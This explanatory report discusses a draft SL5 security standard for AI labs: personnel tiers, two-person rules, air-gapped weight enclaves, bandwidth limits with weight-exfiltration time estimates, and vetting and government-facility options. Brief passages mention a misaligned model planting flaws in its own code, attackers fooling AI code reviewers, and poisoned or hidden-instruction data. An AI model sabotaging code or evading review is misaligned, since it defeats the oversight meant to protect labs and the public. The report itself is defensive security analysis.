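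These rules were written for buildings that hold documents and people, while a data center holds mostly machines. The Task Force has since worked on adapting them. The agenda for NIST's July workshop (NIST, 2026) lists a talk by Luis Cosio, one of the draft's six authors, on "AI705," a version of the directive for AI data centers that covers secure work areas and stray signals.

The draft also sorts every job into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to the access the job gives to covered models and critical systems. Employees at all levels fill in a detailed disclosure form. The obligations increase with each level.

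| Level | Checks and monitoring | Added obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary corporate access) | Background checks, repeated every 18 months; periodic criminal checks and account audits | Standard nondisclosure agreement and consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | The same |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
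| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and references | Give notice of travel; accept two-person approval |
| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | Verified interviews; checks repeated every 13 months; intensive monitoring | Special custodian rules; restrictions after leaving the company |

Two people must approve critical operations on covered models, and for operations on the weights, at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. Anthropic already requires a second person's approval for access to weights, so this rule would change less at Anthropic than the building rules would.

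A stricter two-person rule applies in Red Zones. Two authorized people must be present at all times, and anyone without SenL-5, including SenL-4 staff, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit. The rule seems reasonable for server halls, but researchers would also sit in Red Zones, because the draft allows access to the network only from there. If 100 of the 2,000 researchers at the hypothetical lab held SenL-5, and each could watch ten colleagues, they could escort only 1,000 of the other 1,900 and would get little else done. The lab would have to either give SenL-5 to most of its researchers, which would defeat the purpose of a small top tier, or relax the rule for offices. Later versions of the draft will probably have to treat offices and server halls differently.

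### An experiment run by an AI model

The draft's main use case is research that AI models carry out themselves. An example experiment illustrates how such research crosses the two boundaries. A researcher asks a covered model to find a better order for presenting training data. The model, which runs in the Weight Enclave, writes a plan and the code for 20 small trial runs. This text, about 200 kilobytes in all, passes out of the enclave into the wider SL5 Network.

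Machines there run the code in a confined environment with few privileges. The trials train small models that don't need SL5 protection, so nobody has to sign the code or read every line first. Even if the code contains a hidden instruction to steal files, it can't reach the covered weights or the internet. The scores then go back into the enclave, where the model reads them and proposes the next 20 trials.

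The whole loop stays inside the air gap, so an AI agent can repeat it hundreds of times a day without waiting for people to approve each result that crosses the boundary.

The loop stops when the lab wants to use the new method on a covered model. Training that model involves protected weights, so the lab must test and sign the code before it enters the enclave. Any flaw an attacker had planted in the code would have to get past this review. AI models may do much of the reviewing, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could write inputs to fool them. A misaligned model could also plant the flaw itself. The draft treats such a model as a kind of insider threat but leaves the specific defenses to future versions.

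The better small models predict how large ones behave, the more research a lab can do outside the enclave. If a new data order, for example, helps a small model but not a large one, the lab has to run more of its trials inside, with signed code each time. Working inside the enclave would hinder interpretability researchers most, because they need the real weights and often decide what to measure next only after seeing the last result.

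### How long the weights would take to leave

Under the draft, hardware limits how much data can leave a Weight Enclave per second, even if every other defense fails. Because the limit is physical, it works against a thief nobody has noticed. Thiergart and colleagues do not set a number and list the right threshold as an open question. Each lab is supposed to set its own limit based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

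A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it out of the enclave would take 16,000 seconds (about 4.4 hours) at 1 gigabit per second, or about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that a thief could probably compress the weights to about one bit per parameter before transferring them, then retrain the model to repair the damage. That would cut every transfer time by a factor of 16.

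| Outbound limit | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Copy compressed to one bit per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 28 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 11.6 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5.1 years | 116 days |

These times apply only if the thief has the whole connection. The thief would have to share it with the lab's own traffic or displace that traffic, which someone might notice. But a thief with years to spend could use a small share of the capacity and disguise the stolen data as ordinary answers. The draft therefore adds monitoring for unusual traffic and for data hidden inside other data.

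A tighter limit also leaves less room for useful work. If a token takes up four bytes, 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for 625 AI agents that each produce 50 tokens per second. A lab that worried about compression and wanted to keep the 185 days would have to lower the limit to 62.5 kilobits per second, enough for only 39 agents.

The draft suggests several ways to save capacity. The lab can send only a model's final answer, without the intermediate reasoning. If reasoning made up 90 percent of the tokens, this would raise the number of agents from 625 to 6,250. The lab can also combine results before sending them, or have the covered model send out short plans for less capable models to carry out. These methods work only while the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it, and the draft acknowledges that a lab would otherwise need different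 controls.

Larger transfers require encrypted drives. A few drives could hold the entire model, so an attacker facing a slow connection would have good reason to target the people who carry the drives. The usefulness of the bandwidth limit therefore depends on how well the two-person rules protect those drives.

### What isolation would cost research

Training across several sites would suffer most, because the draft would require Weight Enclaves in different buildings to exchange any large amount of data on physical drives. Thiergart and colleagues say that such training may prove infeasible, and offer one speculative alternative: sites doing reinforcement learning could synchronize once a day. A run that normally synchronized every ten seconds would go from 8,640 exchanges a day to one. A lab whose largest models need more power than one site can supply might have to accept smaller models.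 Thiergart and colleagues ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be made safe enough to relax the rule.

Coding inside the enclave would also become slower and sometimes expensive. Suppose a training run on the hypothetical 10,000-accelerator cluster stops because of a bug, and testing and signing the fix takes three hours. At $2 per accelerator-hour, the idle cluster wastes $60,000. Two such stops a week would cost about $6.2 million a year, which a large lab could afford. The interruption to researchers' thinking probably matters more, though it is harder to estimate in dollars.

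All outside data would have to wait in a separate staging area while software screened it for poisoned examples and hidden instructions. If a lab brought in 10 million documents a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000, people would have 10,000 documents to check each day. At two minutes each, that would take about 42 full-time reviewers. The draft lets a lab review a sample instead. Even a full review would offer limited protection, because the best available detectors don't reliably stop sophisticated attackers. This layer's cost is the hardest in the draft to justify today, though the staging area would at least record what came in.

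A lab can't simply buy the chips the draft requires. These accelerators must keep their memory closed to the server around them, even if an attacker controls that server, and must resist physical tampering. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, memory protection still depends on a secure area in the server's main processor, and commercial chipmakers generally don't claim to stop physical attacks. Current chips also can't prevent an attacker from combining approved operations into an unapproved one. For instance, an attacker might combine an operation that copies a block of memory with one that sends a block of results to the server. In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, the chip checks the order of operations. A lab could instead use larger, prechecked programs whose operations can't be rearranged.

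Chipmakers have to include such features before they finalize a design, so labs need to ask for them years ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise predicts that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years. A lab could therefore follow the draft's advice now, pay for the early steps, and still have no suitable accelerators in 2028.

Until someone publishes figures, claims that SL5 would cripple research or barely slow it are guesses. Neither the draft nor Thiergart's talk quantifies the total loss of productivity, and her objection to government-style compartments concerned a different and stricter system. Anthropic has measured the loss in its own prototype but has not published the result. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a recruitment page for a research fellowship, lists measuring researchers' productivity behind an air gap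 among the projects for new fellows. According to the page, the Task Force also plans to build a prototype SL5 data center with frontier labs this year.

A bank or ministry that disconnects from the internet loses the best coding assistants, but an AI lab makes its own and can run them behind an air gap. Its researchers could use the newest model inside the SL5 Network before any customer had it, while military staff wait months for an approved version. If the assistant ran in a Weight Enclave, its answers would count against the outbound limit, so a tight limit would restrict researchers' use of the lab's most valuable tool.

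The advantage doesn't extend to other companies' code editors, software libraries and web search, which researchers also rely on. The lab would have to negotiate an offline version of each product, host it and screen every update. It would also have to settle practical matters such as working from home, which the Red Zone rules would end for anyone on the network. If the lab started early, it could try a small secure office near where its staff live and adjust based on whether they used it. If it had to isolate itself in an emergency, it would probably just order everyone into the office.

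### Classified contracts as a route to vetting

The assumed attacker could spend years placing a spy on a lab's staff, and it is unclear whether a private company can catch one. The draft's disclosure form, a "Private SF-86," is modeled on the one that applicants for a government clearance fill in. A lab would check the answers against sources that a private employer can lawfully use, which presumably don't include intelligence agencies' files. State laws further limit what a lab can do. The draft questions whether intensive monitoring of employees is feasible in Illinois and in California, where many AI researchers work.

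Thiergart and colleagues say their system is as close to government clearances as a private organization can feasibly get, but they leave open whether it is strong enough. If it isn't, they suggest labs seek government help through classified contracts, information sharing or a new law.

A lab can't simply ask the government to vet the people who guard its weights. RAND explains that a clearance, whether for an employee or a company, requires a sponsor and a need for classified information, and guarding unclassified weights doesn't create that need. A classified contract can provide both the sponsor and the need. If the hypothetical lab had 100 cleared people in its government enclave and needed 40 weight custodians, it could choose them from those 100 and have them split their time between the two roles. The government would then have investigated the people with the most dangerous access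 to the lab's commercial models.

Defense work could thus protect model development directly, though the public record does not show that the existing contracts do this. It could also give a lab better equipment. Government contractors can get network encryptors that the NSA has certified to a higher standard than the draft requires, and may be able to use the Trusted Foundry program for some components. The draft treats both as useful additions if the government cooperates.

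This route has serious limits. Clearances require citizenship, so a lab would have to exclude many of its best-qualified people from the custodian jobs or vet them some other way. The draft itself doesn't require citizenship, but it hasn't settled how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard. The custodians would also need real classified duties, not a nominal role on the contract. And the arrangement would last only as long as the contract. If a lab lost its classified work, as Anthropic did when the department moved that work elsewhere, it might no longer be able to justify clearances for new custodians, even though its weights would be as attractive to spies as before.

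New legislation would avoid that dependence. Nevo proposes that the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the defense agency that handles clearances develop a screening process for AI staff with sensitive access. He acknowledges that this may require exceptions to employment law and points to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. Such a process could cover a lab that sells nothing to the military and could set its own citizenship rule. A lab can seek a classified contract now, however.

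### Government-owned data centers

Nevo would also have the government build the secure facilities. In his 2025 proposal, the Departments of Defense and Energy and the federal AI standards center would first study whether an SL5 data center is feasible and whether they could convert existing buildings. One of the two departments would then fund or build small pilot sites that run finished models but don't pretrain new ones. If the pilots worked, the government would build full-scale sites with the labs, chipmakers and cloud companies, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these sites and public-private partnerships would operate them, much like the Energy Department's national laboratories.

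The first stage looks more achievable than it did when he wrote. In August 2026, RAND published a design for SL5 data centers that only run models, and it says these could be built today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, devices that physically limit data to one direction.

But the pilots would start by hosting sensitive work for government clients, which defense contracts already address, and would leave the training cluster where it was. Nevo also wants them to serve as emergency shelters for models that turn out to be critical only after training. A lab could move such a model in, but it would still have to delete the checkpoints left behind, and it could not undo an earlier theft. The SL5 draft instead starts with training and research inside the boundary, which raises harder engineering problems.

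| | SL5 draft standard | Nevo's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The lab or its data-center supplier | The government |
| First use | Training, research and internal use | Running finished models |
| Who pays | Mainly the lab | Mainly the government, at full scale tens of billions of dollars |
| Who checks the security | The lab's own chief security officer or site manager approves the facility | Government teams attack it every quarter |

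The last row may show the most important difference. Under the draft, a lab's secure rooms are certified by its own security chief, whose company may be racing its rivals. The draft raises the question of whether this provides meaningful assurance. Nevo wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to stage realistic attacks on important AI systems, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and a rogue employee's credentials. A lab could invite such tests without giving up ownership of its buildings, so this part of his proposal would fit the SL5 draft well.

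Public funding would also address the problem Nevo raises, that labs will underinvest in security, because taxpayers would pay for protection that benefits the public. Thiergart suggested cheaper incentives, such as lower power prices or exemptions from building rules for labs that reach a given security level.

A lab that trained its models in a government building would gain protection but give the government leverage over it. When the Department of Defense turned away from Claude, Anthropic kept its clusters and continued developing models. If the department had owned those clusters, Anthropic would have had much more to lose by refusing its terms.
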